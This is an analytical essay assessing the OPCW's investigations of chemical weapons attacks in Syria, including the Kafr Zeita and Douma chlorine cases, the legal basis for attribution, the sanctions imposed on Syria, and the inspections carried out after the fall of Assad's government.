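In autumn 2016, opposition groups were advancing on Hama. Some of their fighters occupied caves in a valley outside Kafr Zeita, about 300 metres from an underground hospital. On the evening of 1 October, a yellow gas cylinder struck the ground near two ventilation openings above the fighters' caves and rolled to the valley floor. Nobody died, but the IIT identified 62 people with symptoms, 35 of whom received hospital treatment.

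The Syrian government had denied using chemical weapons and argued that an attack on an open valley would have been militarily pointless. According to the OPCW (2026), the IIT considered four possibilities: somebody released a chemical brought from elsewhere and planted a used cylinder to incriminate the government; somebody faked the whole scene with an empty cylinder and actors; an aircraft dropped the cylinder; or somebody launched it from the ground.

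#### Was it a real chlorine attack?

The cylinder was the main evidence. The FFM had received it in April 2017, six months after the attack, and the OPCW had kept it since. Authenticated photographs from 2 October 2016 showed it in the valley. The IIT took 12 samples from it. Rust from the cylinder's neck contained seven times as much chloride as rust from its body, as would be expected if liquid chlorine had poured out of the top and run down the side. A chemical that forms when chlorine reacts with the cylinder's yellow paint was 21 times more concentrated at the neck.

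The remains of the brass valve helped date the chlorine release. Chlorine gas strips zinc out of brass and leaves a red-brown layer of copper, which corrosion later covers. The valve was still red-brown in photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack. This counts strongly against the theory that somebody had planted a cylinder from an older attack. It does not rule out a hoax in which somebody opened a full cylinder on the spot, but that person would also have had to make the dents.

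Stamps on the cylinder showed that it was built in 2001 to hold chlorine. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) corrected the table of markings and noted that such cylinders have multiple uses. The markings are therefore weak evidence of who filled this one, and the team's case did not depend on them.

#### Did it fall from an aircraft?

The nose of the cylinder bulged outwards. A ballistics expert simulated impacts on rocky soil and found that the damage matched an impact at 120 metres per second, within 20 degrees of perpendicular to the ground. An object dropped from the sides of the valley, which are only 20 to 30 metres high, would land at no more than about 24 metres per second. Wipe samples showed no explosives that might have caused the damage. The cylinder had also sat in a metal cradle with fins, which made it too big for the improvised cannons common in the war.

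A second expert then ran more than 40,000 simulated drops to find combinations of height and speed that would produce the same impact. Three remained:

| Aircraft | Speed | Height of drop |
|---|---|---|
| Slow helicopter | 10 m/s | above 800 m |
| Fast helicopter | 70 m/s | above 550 m |
| Very slow aeroplane | 110 m/s | no more than 150 m |

The IIT ruled out the aeroplane because it would have had to fly dangerously slowly and low, on a north-west to south-east course that no witness described, and because the cradle was too flimsy to hang reliably under a wing. Twenty witnesses also said they had seen or heard a helicopter. It was already dark, so what they heard probably mattered more than what they saw. Few helicopters flying over Syria could carry a cylinder of this size and let a crew push it out of the back, and the team settled on the Mi-8/17, a Soviet-designed transport helicopter.

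The argument is hard to fault up to this point, because the chemistry, the dent and the witness accounts are different kinds of evidence and all support an air drop. The armed groups had no manned aircraft, so an air drop also refutes the claim that they staged the attack.

#### Whose helicopter was it?

The next steps rest on weaker evidence. The IIT listed 13 airbases within range. The opposition held six of them, and the team considered a seventh, at Aleppo, unsuitable for such a mission. Satellite pictures showed Mi-8/17s at four of the remaining six in the months around the attack. To choose among these four, the team relied on military experts and witnesses, including at least five spotters, who watched for aircraft and warned people by radio. These sources pointed to Hama, 34 kilometres away.

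In September 2025 the new Syrian government gave the IIT the flight records for Hama on the day of the attack, which show no matching flight. Experts told the team that the former government might well have kept a chemical mission out of the official log. That is plausible, but it means the records could have confirmed the finding without being able to count against it. The team also had recordings, supposedly of the pilot talking to flight control, but could not authenticate them and did not rely on them.

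Russia also flew Mi-8/17s in Syria, and one of the four bases, Khmeimim, was its main air base in the country. The IIT wrote that it had no information pointing to any operator other than the Syrian air force. The munition's design is better evidence that Syria was responsible. This was the first known attack with a cylinder in a three-finned cradle, and the IIT found similar munitions in later attacks that it attributed to Syria. It argued that a hoaxer in 2016 would have copied an existing design, since nobody could have known that this one would become standard. This is a clever argument against staging, but as evidence of Syrian responsibility it is only as strong as the attributions in the IIT's earlier reports.

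Hama's Mi-8/17 helicopters formally belonged to a squadron of the 63rd Helicopter Brigade. Documents and at least one witness indicated that the air force had put several of them under the Tiger Forces, who were fighting to stop the advance on Hama. The team named the unit and its commander, although his name is blacked out in the published report. The team also had information that the high command had delegated to field commanders the authority to use chlorine. As at Ltamenah, it could not trace the order for this attack.

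The evidence for a helicopter is therefore very strong, the evidence that it was Syrian is strong, and the finding on the Tiger Forces meets the "reasonable grounds" standard but does not far exceed it. The IIT gave all three findings the same label, so readers must infer these differences from its reasoning.

### Did the Conference have the power to create the team?

Russia compared the OPCW to a sinking ship after the 2018 vote (Newstalk, *Russia has compared the global chemical weapons watchdog to a sinking ship*, 2018). Russia and other states objected on legal grounds that the Convention does not give the OPCW the task of assigning blame, which they said belongs to the Security Council.

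The supporters relied on Article VIII, which lets the Conference decide on "any questions, matters or issues related to this Convention" that a member raises, and makes the Conference responsible for reviewing compliance. It also requires the Secretariat to carry out functions the Conference delegates to it. Using a chemical weapon is the worst breach of the treaty a member can commit, so the question of which member did it is plainly related to the Convention.

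"Any" cannot mean that two thirds of the voters may impose whatever duties they like on the rest, because new duties would require an amendment, which a single opposing vote can block. The 2018 decision instructed the OPCW's own staff, the Secretariat, and created no new duties for members. The staff still could not force anyone to talk to them, and members had already promised under Article VII to cooperate with the Secretariat.

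The Conference acknowledged in the decision itself that the Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security. That is not a strong argument for leaving it to the Council to name the attackers, because primary responsibility is not exclusive. The OPCW could also hardly refer a grave case to the Council or suspend a state's rights without first forming a view on which state was at fault.

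Russia has a better case when it comes to identifying individuals. The Convention comes closest to attribution in its rule on reporting clues to the origin of the weapons. The 2018 decision built on this rule by directing the Secretariat to identify perpetrators "by" reporting on origin. But a weapon's origin doesn't always show who used it, since a rebel group could fire a shell stolen from an army depot. The IIT also gave "perpetrators" the broad meaning it had in the JIM's mandate, which came from the Security Council. The Convention leaves the prosecution of individuals to governments.

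On balance, the supporters are right about naming states. To justify naming individuals, they have to rely on the Conference's general powers. The IIT reduced this problem by making no findings of guilt and withholding most names from the public. No court has decided the question. The Convention allows the OPCW to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly agrees, but neither side has obtained one.

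Russia's vote for the JIM in 2015 is consistent with its legal position, because the Security Council authorised that body, but it is equally consistent with Russia preferring the one forum where it could end an investigation.

### Ninety days to comply

The Executive Council responded to the first IIT report three months later, on 9 July 2020. It gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, and to declare all the chemical weapons it still had, including any chlorine not meant for lawful purposes. Syria also had to resolve every outstanding issue in its original declaration within that time. The OPCW set out these demands again in its May 2026 report.

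The Council adopted the decision by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. The decision needed 28 votes to pass. Russia, China and Iran voted against.

According to HSToday, the Council reasoned that Syria's use of chemical weapons established "by direct implication" that it had failed to declare and destroy all of them. Using sarin in 2017 does prove that Syria possessed it, which was a breach. But it proves that the original declaration was false only if Syria had kept the sarin from before 2013 rather than making it afterwards. The JIM's chemical comparison for Khan Shaykhun fits either account, because Syria could have saved the precursor and mixed the sarin later.

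Syria could not realistically have met all three demands in 90 days. The DAT had spent six years on the outstanding issues, and nobody could have settled them in three months, even with a willing government. Syria could have met the first demand quickly, but only by admitting to attacks that it denied. So the decision probably served less to get answers than to create a clear failure that the Conference could act on. Syria had completed none of the measures when the 90 days ran out, and still had completed none in May 2026.

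The Council had also ordered special inspections in Syria. In May 2026 the Secretariat was still monitoring the security situation so it could carry them out.

### The members impose penalties

In April 2021 the Conference suspended several of Syria's rights and privileges, including its rights to vote and to stand for election to the Executive Council, the first time it had done this to a member. Syria remained bound by its obligations and was to regain its rights once the Director-General reported that it had completed the three measures. In November 2025, after the change of government, the Conference let the Executive Council decide when to restore them.

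The Conference went further on 30 November 2023, when it recommended collective measures under Article XII. It recommended that members prevent the transfer to Syria of certain chemicals that could serve as precursors, and of equipment and technology for making them. Because this wasn't binding, each government had to decide whether to change its export controls. In the preamble, members also wrote that those responsible for developing, possessing or using chemical weapons must be held accountable.

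Support changed over the three votes:

| Conference decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the IIT, June 2018 | 82 | 24 | 26 |
| Suspend Syria's rights, April 2021 | 87 | 15 | 34 |
| Recommend collective measures, November 2023 | 69 | 10 | 45 |

With each decision, fewer members voted against and more abstained. Perhaps fewer governments wanted to defend Syria as the reports accumulated, but more were reluctant to help punish it. By 2023, the support of a little over a third of the OPCW's 193 members was enough to recommend trade restrictions, because abstentions did not count as votes.

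These penalties were mild for a government accused of gassing its own people, and they did not make it comply. The OPCW could do little more on its own.

### Evidence for the courts

Because the IIT could not try anyone, the Conference told the Secretariat in 2018 to preserve its evidence and share it with the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism, a UN body the General Assembly had created in December 2016. The Mechanism collects evidence of serious crimes committed in Syria since March 2011 and prepares case files for prosecutors in national or international courts that have jurisdiction. States created both the Mechanism and the IIT by majority vote, without needing the Security Council's approval.

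The IIT organised its work with later trials in mind. It kept its records on a network with no outside connection, and its software logged every access in a log that staff could not erase. The team also recorded who had held each item and where. Witnesses decide whether the OPCW may pass on their identities, and every transfer of material must also follow the OPCW's confidentiality rules. In March 2026 the OPCW was still reviewing material for possible transfer.

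The Kafr Zeita report identifies a commander, but a prosecutor would probably still have to prove that he ordered the attack or knew about it, and the IIT could not establish the chain of command. Syria was poorly equipped to try the case because, as of July 2025, it had not adopted the criminal legislation that the Convention requires of every member.

### Who paid for the investigations?

The OPCW has financed much of its Syrian work through voluntary trust funds. Members gave more than €48 million for the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons in 2013 and 2014. By March 2026, contributions and pledges to a separate Trust Fund for Syria Missions had reached €64 million. Its donors were the European Union and 28 states, mostly Western but including Japan, South Korea and Chile.

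All 28 donors had voted for the IIT in 2018, and none of the 24 states that opposed it had contributed. This does not show that the donors influenced the findings. The IIT included staff from all five of the OPCW's regional groups, and the JIM and the IIT also blamed Islamic State for attacks, including two on the same opposition-held town. But the funding arrangement made it easy for Russia to present the investigations as a Western project. The missions also depended on a small group of governments whose interest in Syria might not last.

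Voluntary money let the OPCW expand its work in Syria without asking the opponents of that work to pay for it. Financing an investigation entirely from the regular budget would have given it a broader base, but would have led to the same political fight each time the members approved a new budget.

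## What was disputed about the Douma investigation, and which objections stand?

The IIT concluded in January 2023 that a Syrian helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on Douma in April 2018 and that the gas had killed 43 people. By then two former OPCW inspectors had disputed the FFM's earlier report on the attack, and Syria, Russia and some Western academics and activists had taken up their case. The IIT answered most, but not all, of the technical objections well. The OPCW's treatment of the two inspectors is harder to defend.

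### From the attack to the leaks

In April 2018 Douma was the last opposition-held town in eastern Ghouta, which Syrian forces had besieged for five years. Talks between Russia and Jaysh al-Islam, the armed group that controlled the town, broke down on 6 April, and heavy air strikes resumed. The next evening, reports emerged of a chemical attack on two residential buildings. At one, which the OPCW calls Location 2, a yellow gas cylinder lay on a rooftop balcony with its nose in a hole in the floor, and there were dozens of bodies below. At the other, Location 4, a similar cylinder lay on a bed in a top-floor flat with a hole in the ceiling. Nobody died there because the building was empty. Jaysh al-Islam negotiated its surrender on the morning of 8 April, and people with knowledge of the talks told the IIT that the attack had played a key role in that decision (OPCW, 2023).

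The FFM reached the scene late. Its full team was in Damascus by 15 April but did not enter Douma until 21 April, according to the OPCW's interim report (2018). Russian officers had visited Location 2 on 9 April, and Russian military police had patrolled the town since 12 April. When UN security staff went to look at the sites on 18 April, their escort came under fire and a grenade exploded at Location 2. The United States, France and Britain launched missile strikes on 14 April, a week before any inspector saw the evidence.

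The interim report of 6 July 2018 contained few conclusions. Laboratories had found no nerve agent, but they had found "various chlorinated organic chemicals" at both buildings, and the FFM was still working out what these meant. In its final report of 1 March 2019, the OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019), the FFM found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. It thought the chemical was likely chlorine gas and that the two cylinders were a "possible" source.

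Ten weeks later, the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media published an "Engineering Assessment" by Ian Henderson, a long-serving OPCW inspector who had reached a different view of the cylinders. Later that year, a former official using the name "Alex" also challenged the investigation. WikiLeaks published an internal e-mail on 23 November 2019 and five more documents on 14 December. Four of these six documents concerned the preparation of the interim report, according to *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019), an article on the al-bab blog.

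### Did the cylinders fall, or did somebody put them there?

LobeLog's *Did Assad Really Use Chemical Weapons in Douma?* quotes Henderson's view that there was a "higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed" than that an aircraft had dropped them. For Location 2, he calculated that a cylinder falling from 500 metres would have gone through the rooftop floor. The actual cylinder had stuck in the hole, so he concluded that someone had probably placed it in an existing crater. For Location 4, he could find no way for the cylinder to pass through the hole with its valve intact, or to bounce sideways onto the bed afterwards.

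Henderson gave his assessment to the IIT in 2019. The IIT hired an impact specialist and a trajectory specialist, and published its reply in 2023. Its main criticism was that Henderson had assumed a minimum drop height of 500 metres without giving a reason. Bellingcat's *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 2* (2020) had already made the same criticism. Even if a cylinder dropped from 500 metres would have gone through the floor, this one may have failed to do so because it fell from a lower height. The impact specialist could reproduce the crater with a cylinder hitting the floor nose-down at 55 metres per second, which corresponds to a drop of about 175 metres.

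At Location 4, the long hole and the cylinder's flattened side suggested that the cylinder had landed almost flat. Simulations showed that it would have needed a speed of at least 50 to 60 metres per second to break through the roof, which means a fall of at least about 140 metres. The nearest taller building stood about 16 metres higher than Location 4, so the IIT also had testers drop a replica from that height onto a replica roof, and it did not break through. The specialist found no sign that an explosive charge had made either hole.

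Henderson's point about the size of the hole was reasonable, because the cylinder and its metal cradle measured about 167.5 centimetres and the hole 166. But the impact had bent the fins and torn the back of the cradle, and the IIT estimated that the damaged assembly was only about 150 centimetres long.

The bounce onto the bed is the least satisfying part of the IIT's account. Its experts thought that the cylinder lost most of its speed in the roof, struck the floor gently, turned over and came to rest facing the other way. They pointed to a wardrobe that was damaged on top but not on the side. The IIT called this explanation plausible but described no experiment that reproduced it. But an odd resting place is not surprising for a tumbling cylinder, and someone staging an air drop would have made it more convincing by leaving the cylinder under the hole in the roof.

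The trajectory simulations are also limited evidence, even though the expert ran almost 80,000 of them. Changing the angle of release from 101 to 105 degrees was enough to turn a flat landing into a nose-first one. A model this sensitive can show that one helicopter could have dropped both cylinders from the same height, but it could also fit many other landings. For Location 2, the model applies only if the cylinder hit the floor directly. Damage to the wall above suggests that it may have hit the wall first, in which case nobody can calculate the drop height.

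A drop from 175 metres would also have put the helicopter within rifle range of a town full of armed opponents, but the evidence allows for a higher drop. The cylinder at Location 2 fell from higher up if it hit the wall first, and the IIT's upper limit for Location 4 was about 1,000 metres.

Anyone who believes the cylinders were planted has to explain why two roofs had damage that a 16-metre drop could not cause, and why the two cylinders had dents that matched the damage. The IIT's argument that nobody could have carried the cylinders upstairs unnoticed is weaker. The IIT said they weighed nearly 300 kilograms each, but a full cylinder weighs that much, and in one version of the staging claim the cylinders were empty.

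Flight records support the air drop but don't prove it. Fourteen witnesses told the IIT that the attack happened between 19:10 and 19:40. Five Mi-8/17 helicopters took off from the Dumayr air base between 19:00 and 19:23, and observers recorded five over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. The evidence as a whole makes manual placement very unlikely, although the drop height at Location 2 and the path of the cylinder found on the bed remain uncertain.

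### Could bleach explain the chlorine compounds?

Chlorine gas disappears within hours, so the laboratories had to look for compounds that form when it reacts with wood, concrete or fabric. After the leaks, critics objected that the laboratories had found only parts per billion of these compounds, and that household bleach could have left them. The FFM was open to this objection because its term "reactive chlorine" covers bleach as well as chlorine gas.

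The IIT answered with a different argument, based on which compounds were found where. Phenols, a common group of organic chemicals, can pick up chlorine atoms one at a time. The IIT's chemist explained that bleach can add up to three, but that adding a fourth takes chlorine gas in high concentration. Laboratories found the four-chlorine compound, tetrachlorophenol, in concrete from the room under the cylinder at Location 2, and on a pillow cover and flakes of wall paint at Location 4. They found only phenols with one or two chlorine atoms in concrete from the street outside Location 2, and no reportable amount of any of these compounds in a control sample from 20 metres away. Some wood preservatives also contain tetrachlorophenol, but always with a related five-chlorine compound that was missing from these samples.

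The wood samples provided a separate test. Conifer wood from the basement of Location 2 and from the bed at Location 4 contained both trichlorophenol and bornyl chloride, and the chemist knew of no single substance other than chlorine gas that produces both. A laboratory then exposed parts of the wood samples to more chlorine to see how much unreacted material remained. In the basement and in the room under the cylinder, wood from floor level had reacted more than wood from about two metres up, as would be expected with a heavy gas. To fake these results, a hoaxer would have had to treat the wood with bleach and hydrochloric acid in turn, rinse it in between, and guess which pieces the inspectors would take.

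There are some weaknesses in this evidence:

- The concrete with tetrachlorophenol at Location 2 came from a third party who had collected it on 8 April, and the IIT had to reconstruct its chain of custody. The finding does not depend on that sample, because the FFM itself collected the pillow cover and the paint.
- One control sample of concrete is not many for ruling out background contamination.
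- Scientists learned how chlorine marks conifer wood largely through this investigation. That made the marks hard to fake in 2018, but it also means that the method had little track record.
- The IIT named the compounds and ranked the exposure of the wood, but did not give the measured concentrations in its discussion of the chemistry. An outside chemist therefore cannot check the objection about parts per billion.

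The bleach theory still seems unlikely, because it requires a liquid to have left a gas-like pattern in two buildings. But the chemical evidence can't establish how the gas arrived. Carrying a full cylinder upstairs and opening it would have left similar traces, and only the impact evidence counts against that explanation.

### Do the deaths fit chlorine?

The leaks also revealed that toxicologists consulted in 2018 had doubted whether chlorine explained what they saw in the videos. Chlorine has a strong smell and people usually try to get away from it, yet many of the victims had apparently collapsed close together inside the building, with foam around their mouths.

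The IIT gave anonymised accounts from 55 people to a toxicologist who was new to the case, and obtained two independent models of how the gas had spread. In the models, the gas blocked escape from the third floor after about 20 seconds and from the second floor after 60 seconds, and every floor reached a lethal concentration within three minutes. The IIT estimated the concentration at 1,000 parts per million or more. Chlorine kills people within minutes at concentrations above 400 parts per million.

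The victims' movements are consistent with this account. Many residents had been sheltering in the basement from conventional air strikes. The usual advice in a gas attack was to go upstairs, because chlorine sinks, and those who followed it climbed towards the cylinder. Most of the dead lay on the stairs and the first and second floors. Fernando Arias, then Director-General, said in UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* that the basement and the upper floors "were lethal places to stay".

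This is a good explanation of why people did not escape, but the IIT was less thorough about the symptoms. It acknowledged that none of them was unique to chlorine, and attributed contorted limbs to seizures from lack of oxygen. But it also listed constricted pupils, a classic sign of nerve agents, without explaining how chlorine would cause them. Pupils can change after death, and the laboratories had found no nerve agent in the plasma or environmental samples, so this symptom does not make sarin a likely explanation, but the IIT's account is still incomplete. Its section on symptoms also did not discuss the earlier toxicologists' doubts or explain why its own expert disagreed with them.

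Examining the bodies might have settled the matter. The FFM told Syria in 2018 that it intended to exhume some of them, and it began to prepare, but the IIT still relied on testimony, photographs and video to describe the dead. The models are also hard to assess from outside. The IIT wrote that they allowed for differences in how full the cylinder was and how fast the gas spread, but in the next paragraph it wrote that every simulation released the same amount of gas at the same rate.

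Another theory was that someone had brought in the bodies of people killed elsewhere. The IIT saw no wounds on them, and their stiffness in the early hours of 8 April indicated that they had died no more than about 9 to 16 hours before. They could still have died elsewhere within that time, but somebody would have had to kill 43 people without visible injury and move the bodies under bombardment.

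More than 100 people came to the nearby hospital, most with mild symptoms, and the toxicologist conceded that dust from the air strikes might have caused some of the mild cases. This may explain some of the conflicting testimony, because a hospital worker who remembered only people choking on dust could be telling the truth even if the deaths 200 metres away were not staged.

### How the OPCW dealt with the dissent

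Arias said the OPCW encouraged "serious and professional" internal debate, according to *Leaked OPCW documents*. He said the FFM had no mandate to name culprits, so it had left out Henderson's assessment, which "pointed at possible attribution", according to SABC News.

This explanation is weak. The FFM had commissioned three outside engineers to study the same craters, and its final report described a cylinder passing through the ceiling at Location 4. Only the Syrian government and its Russian ally flew aircraft over Douma, so an air drop pointed to a culprit at least as clearly as manual placement did. A better reason would have been that Henderson's assessment came too late for the final report. It is dated 27 February 2019, and Bellingcat reported that he delivered it less than a day before the report came out. But the OPCW could still have answered it soon afterwards, and the IIT's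 detailed reply took almost four years.

In July 2019 Arias opened an inquiry into possible breaches of confidentiality. His deputy led it with the help of two outside investigators, according to Melono's *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* (2020). They interviewed 29 people. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concerned "Inspector A" (Henderson) and "Inspector B". Both men refused to take part, so the findings give only the OPCW's side.

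According to the inquiry, Henderson was never a member of the FFM, though he had helped from the command post in Damascus and taken measurements at one of the sites. After his team leader told him to stop contacting outside companies, he secretly enlisted university professors to study the cylinders, let them believe that the OPCW had officially hired them, and gave them a USB drive containing highly classified material. The investigators found too little evidence to conclude that either inspector had leaked the assessment to the website.

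Inspector B was on the FFM and helped draft the interim report, but he never left the command post because he lacked the training to go into the field. He raised concerns about a draft, then confirmed in writing that he agreed with the published version. He left the OPCW at the end of August 2018, six months before the final report, and kept lobbying former colleagues about the investigation. The OPCW stressed that the FFM did most of its analysis in its last seven months, after Henderson had stopped assisting it. Inspector B left about a month into that period, so neither man had seen all the evidence.

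If the account of the USB drive is right, Henderson broke rules that any inspectorate needs. Syria would have had reason to complain if an inspector had handed its secrets to strangers. But the inquiry did not test whether Henderson's engineering was sound, and the campaigning website Antiwar.com complained about this in *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020). Testing the engineering was outside the inquiry's purpose, yet for three years the inquiry was the OPCW's most prominent response to the dissent. This made the OPCW look more interested in the inspectors' conduct than in whether they were right.

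### Error, suppression and political direction

Critics have charged that the FFM got the facts wrong, that managers suppressed dissent, and that governments dictated the result. They have tended to treat these charges as one, but the evidence for each is very different.

*Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* makes the most useful case that the FFM erred. It criticises the FFM for considering no competing explanation, merging all the testimony into one account without analysing the discrepancies, and not explaining why it interviewed new witnesses in October 2018. These are fair criticisms of how the FFM reported its work, but they do not show that its conclusion was wrong. The IIT later examined the rival explanations one by one. Its basic finding, that chlorine from two air-dropped cylinders killed people, has survived the objections.

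The charge of suppression is partly justified. The first sentence of a leaked draft from June 2018, the OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), referred to the mission's "findings and conclusions", but the version published in July offered only "an update" on its work. Someone therefore decided to hold the conclusions back. That may have been ordinary caution, since most of the analysis was still to come, and Inspector B accepted the July text. The clearer failure came later, when the OPCW published its final report without telling readers that an experienced inspector who had worked at the scene disagreed about the cylinders.

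*Political direction.* McKeigue, Miller and colleagues (2019) alleged in *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled* that a French diplomat serving as the Director-General's chief of cabinet was the real head of the organisation. Others argued that the FFM had manipulated the evidence to justify the missile strikes. France, Britain and the United States had an interest in the outcome, since they had bombed Syria before the inspectors reported, but neither that interest nor an official's nationality is evidence that anyone gave orders. The FFM also rejected early claims of nerve agent use in Douma and was cautious about the cylinders, and one would not expect either from a report written to vindicate the strikes.

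Russia had rejected the final report on the day it appeared and said that the White Helmets had staged the attack, according to The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma* (2019). The leaks gave Russia a critic from inside the OPCW, which it had lacked. At an informal meeting of Security Council members in January 2020, a speaker, presumably Henderson, said that by July 2018 the team had had "serious misgivings that a chemical attack had occurred", according to an account circulated by the United Nations (2020). The speaker also insisted that he was not a whistleblower, held the OPCW in the highest regard, and wanted science and engineering to resolve the matter. Maxim Grigoriev, who heads a Russian foundation, then presented his own investigation, based on 15 witnesses. The meeting thus combined a technical disagreement with the Russian claim of a hoax, which the disagreement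 does not establish.

Testimony from either side calls for caution. The IIT received reliable indications that medical staff and rescuers who knew about the attack had faced threats and coercion. It also did not contact some potential witnesses because doing so might have endangered them.

Alex's first claims appeared several weeks before the first leaked e-mail. This helped the public campaign because his supporters used the time to present the claims as established fact, according to *Leaked OPCW documents*. Bellingcat and Forensic Architecture, a research group that builds digital models of attack sites, publicly compared Henderson's assessment with the FFM's report. The OPCW was much slower to respond publicly. When the IIT finally asked for evidence of staging, Syria did not reply and Russia answered that the IIT was illegal. Syria dismissed the IIT's conclusion in January 2023, ICTJ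 reported.

### What the design of the investigation contributed

Staff secrecy made the dispute worse. OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that bind them even after they leave, and only the Director-General can release them from these, so an inspector who thinks a report is wrong cannot lawfully publish the measurements that might prove it. Secrecy also keeps the OPCW from fully defending itself. In January 2023 the three engineering studies that the FFM had commissioned were still not public, so readers had to choose between a complete leaked document and mere summaries of the studies that contradicted it.

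The confidentiality inquiry did not mention any procedure through which Henderson could have put his disagreement on record. Its remedies were compulsory training, yearly staff declarations, and a review of the rules that might add further duties of secrecy. These may prevent another leak, but they do not give the next dissenting inspector a better way to record an objection. A short annex stating the minority view and the team's reply would have taken little effort in March 2019, and the leak in May would then have revealed much less.

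The FFM also depended on governments that disputed its findings. Syria and Russia controlled the scene for more than a week before the FFM arrived. Syrian officials did not let it into some locked flats at Location 2, saying they had no authority to force entry. The cylinders stayed in Syria, which later reported them destroyed, and the IIT never saw them or the buildings. But this dependence also makes it hard to argue that the inspectors planted the chlorine compounds, because Syrian representatives watched them take the samples in Douma.

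Finally, nobody outside the Secretariat reviewed the result. Syria and Russia sent technical comments on the final report, and the OPCW (2019) responded in writing that May. In April 2020 Syria sent the OPCW more questions, about the confidentiality inquiry, and asked it to publish them. In each exchange the Secretariat was responding to questions about its own work. The IIT used new experts and ran new tests, which is much of what an appeal would have done, but it belonged to the same Secretariat and started from the FFM's finding. A panel of outside scientists with access to the classified data could have examined Henderson's calculations in 2019, while the cylinders still existed.

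## What did access after December 2024 show about the earlier investigations?

Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024, and the former rebels who took over soon invited the OPCW back. Inspectors could now visit places, read documents and question people that the old government had kept from them, and compare the results with their earlier conclusions. Their findings have borne out the DAT's central claim that Syria had hidden part of its chemical weapons programme. Yet in September 2026, after a year and a half of fieldwork, all 19 outstanding issues were still open.

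### The OPCW returns to Damascus

On 8 February 2025 Fernando Arias, then Director-General, met the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, and the foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, in Damascus. The OPCW contrasted the open talks with "11 years of obstruction" under Assad, according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025). Arias brought a member of the IIT, the first from that team to work in Syria. A month later al-Shaibani attended the Executive Council in The Hague and called his attendance a first in Syria's history (TRT Global's *Első alkalom Szíria történetében*).

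Inspectors made their first two trips from 12 to 21 March and from 14 to 25 April. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, told the Security Council that Syria had issued visas, provided escorts and given "unfettered access" to sites and people (UN, *International Support Key to Fully Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*). Four years earlier, a single refused visa had kept the DAT out for months.

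On 1 June 2025 Arias put all the Syrian work under a new Office of Special Missions (OSM). The office coordinates the checks on Syria's declaration, the investigations of alleged attacks, the identification of perpetrators and the destruction of whatever is found. The mandates remain legally separate. Combining the work helps because a retired officer who knows where the army kept its bombs may also know who ordered them loaded. It would have been risky under Assad, whose government talked to the DAT but refused to deal with the IIT, and might have denied all access to a single office that did both jobs.

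In October 2025 the OPCW re-established a continuous presence in Damascus, with rotating teams of specialists.

### More than 100 places to look

Syria originally declared 26 locations containing 46 facilities. In July 2025 the OPCW reported that information from member states pointed to possibly more than 100 others. It plans to visit them all, but mines and other dangers make some hard to reach. In March 2026 its staff had to leave Syria, two and a half weeks after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. They resumed work there later in the spring.

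By late May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and collected 19 samples, some of them from decaying buried barrels, according to the OPCW. The OPCW thought Syria might have to declare at least four of the locations. Laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product in the samples taken in August 2025, and a second agent in those taken in January 2026. The OPCW did not publicly name either agent.

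The inspectors also received far more documents than the DAT had ever seen. On 15 January 2026 the Syrian authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes, and in March they added three more containing over 7,500 pages. Syria's UN ambassador, Ibrahim Olabi, said Syria had supplied more than 60,000 pages by June (quoted in Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). That autumn, Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* put the total at more than 100,000 documents. Analysts in The Hague still have to work through them.

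Former members of the weapons programme also agreed to interviews. The OPCW said in March 2026 that their accounts further supported its conclusion that the old government had not declared everything. It has published no details, so outsiders cannot tell which of the DAT's suspicions the witnesses confirmed.

### The bombs and rockets of May 2026

In early May 2026, a team set out for several undeclared sites in the northern coastal region and central Syria. Before the team finished, the OPCW announced that it had found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

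In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (2026), Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, an advocacy group, counts more than 70 rockets and bombs. He also lists ingredients for sarin, mixing and storage equipment, and hexamine, a stabilising additive that he calls a technical signature of the government's sarin. Hexamine has ordinary uses, for example in fuel tablets, so finding it with sarin ingredients is stronger evidence than finding it alone.

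The United States identified the munitions as M4000 aerial bombs and Volcano rockets. It said they resembled those used at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and Ghouta in 2013, according to the UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), an automatic transcript of a Security Council meeting that September. The FFM had no munition parts from Khan Shaykhun. The discovery of such bombs in Syria makes the later finding against the government more credible, but bombs found in storage cannot establish who dropped one at Khan Shaykhun nine years earlier. The bombs and rockets do not help settle the dispute about Douma, which concerns two gas cylinders.

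Abdulghany concludes that Syria's 2013 declaration was a deliberate fraud. That is probably right, since a government is unlikely to overlook munitions at several sites. But the discovery alone does not show which items Syria already had when it filed the declaration. Rockets of the type used at Ghouta, at least, existed two months before the filing, and the captured papers may provide dates for the other items.

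That May, Syria also disclosed that it had detained 18 people suspected of involvement in the old programme, according to Al-Bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts* (2026). In September, Olabi said Syria was preparing its first court hearing on the use of chemical weapons.

### A corrected declaration and restored rights

On 15 June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and two storage facilities, at al-Qutayfah and Homs. Syria was keeping the newly discovered material in the storage facilities, so they are not necessarily depots that Assad's government had concealed. The production facility may be more important, but the public accounts do not include what Syria made there or how much.

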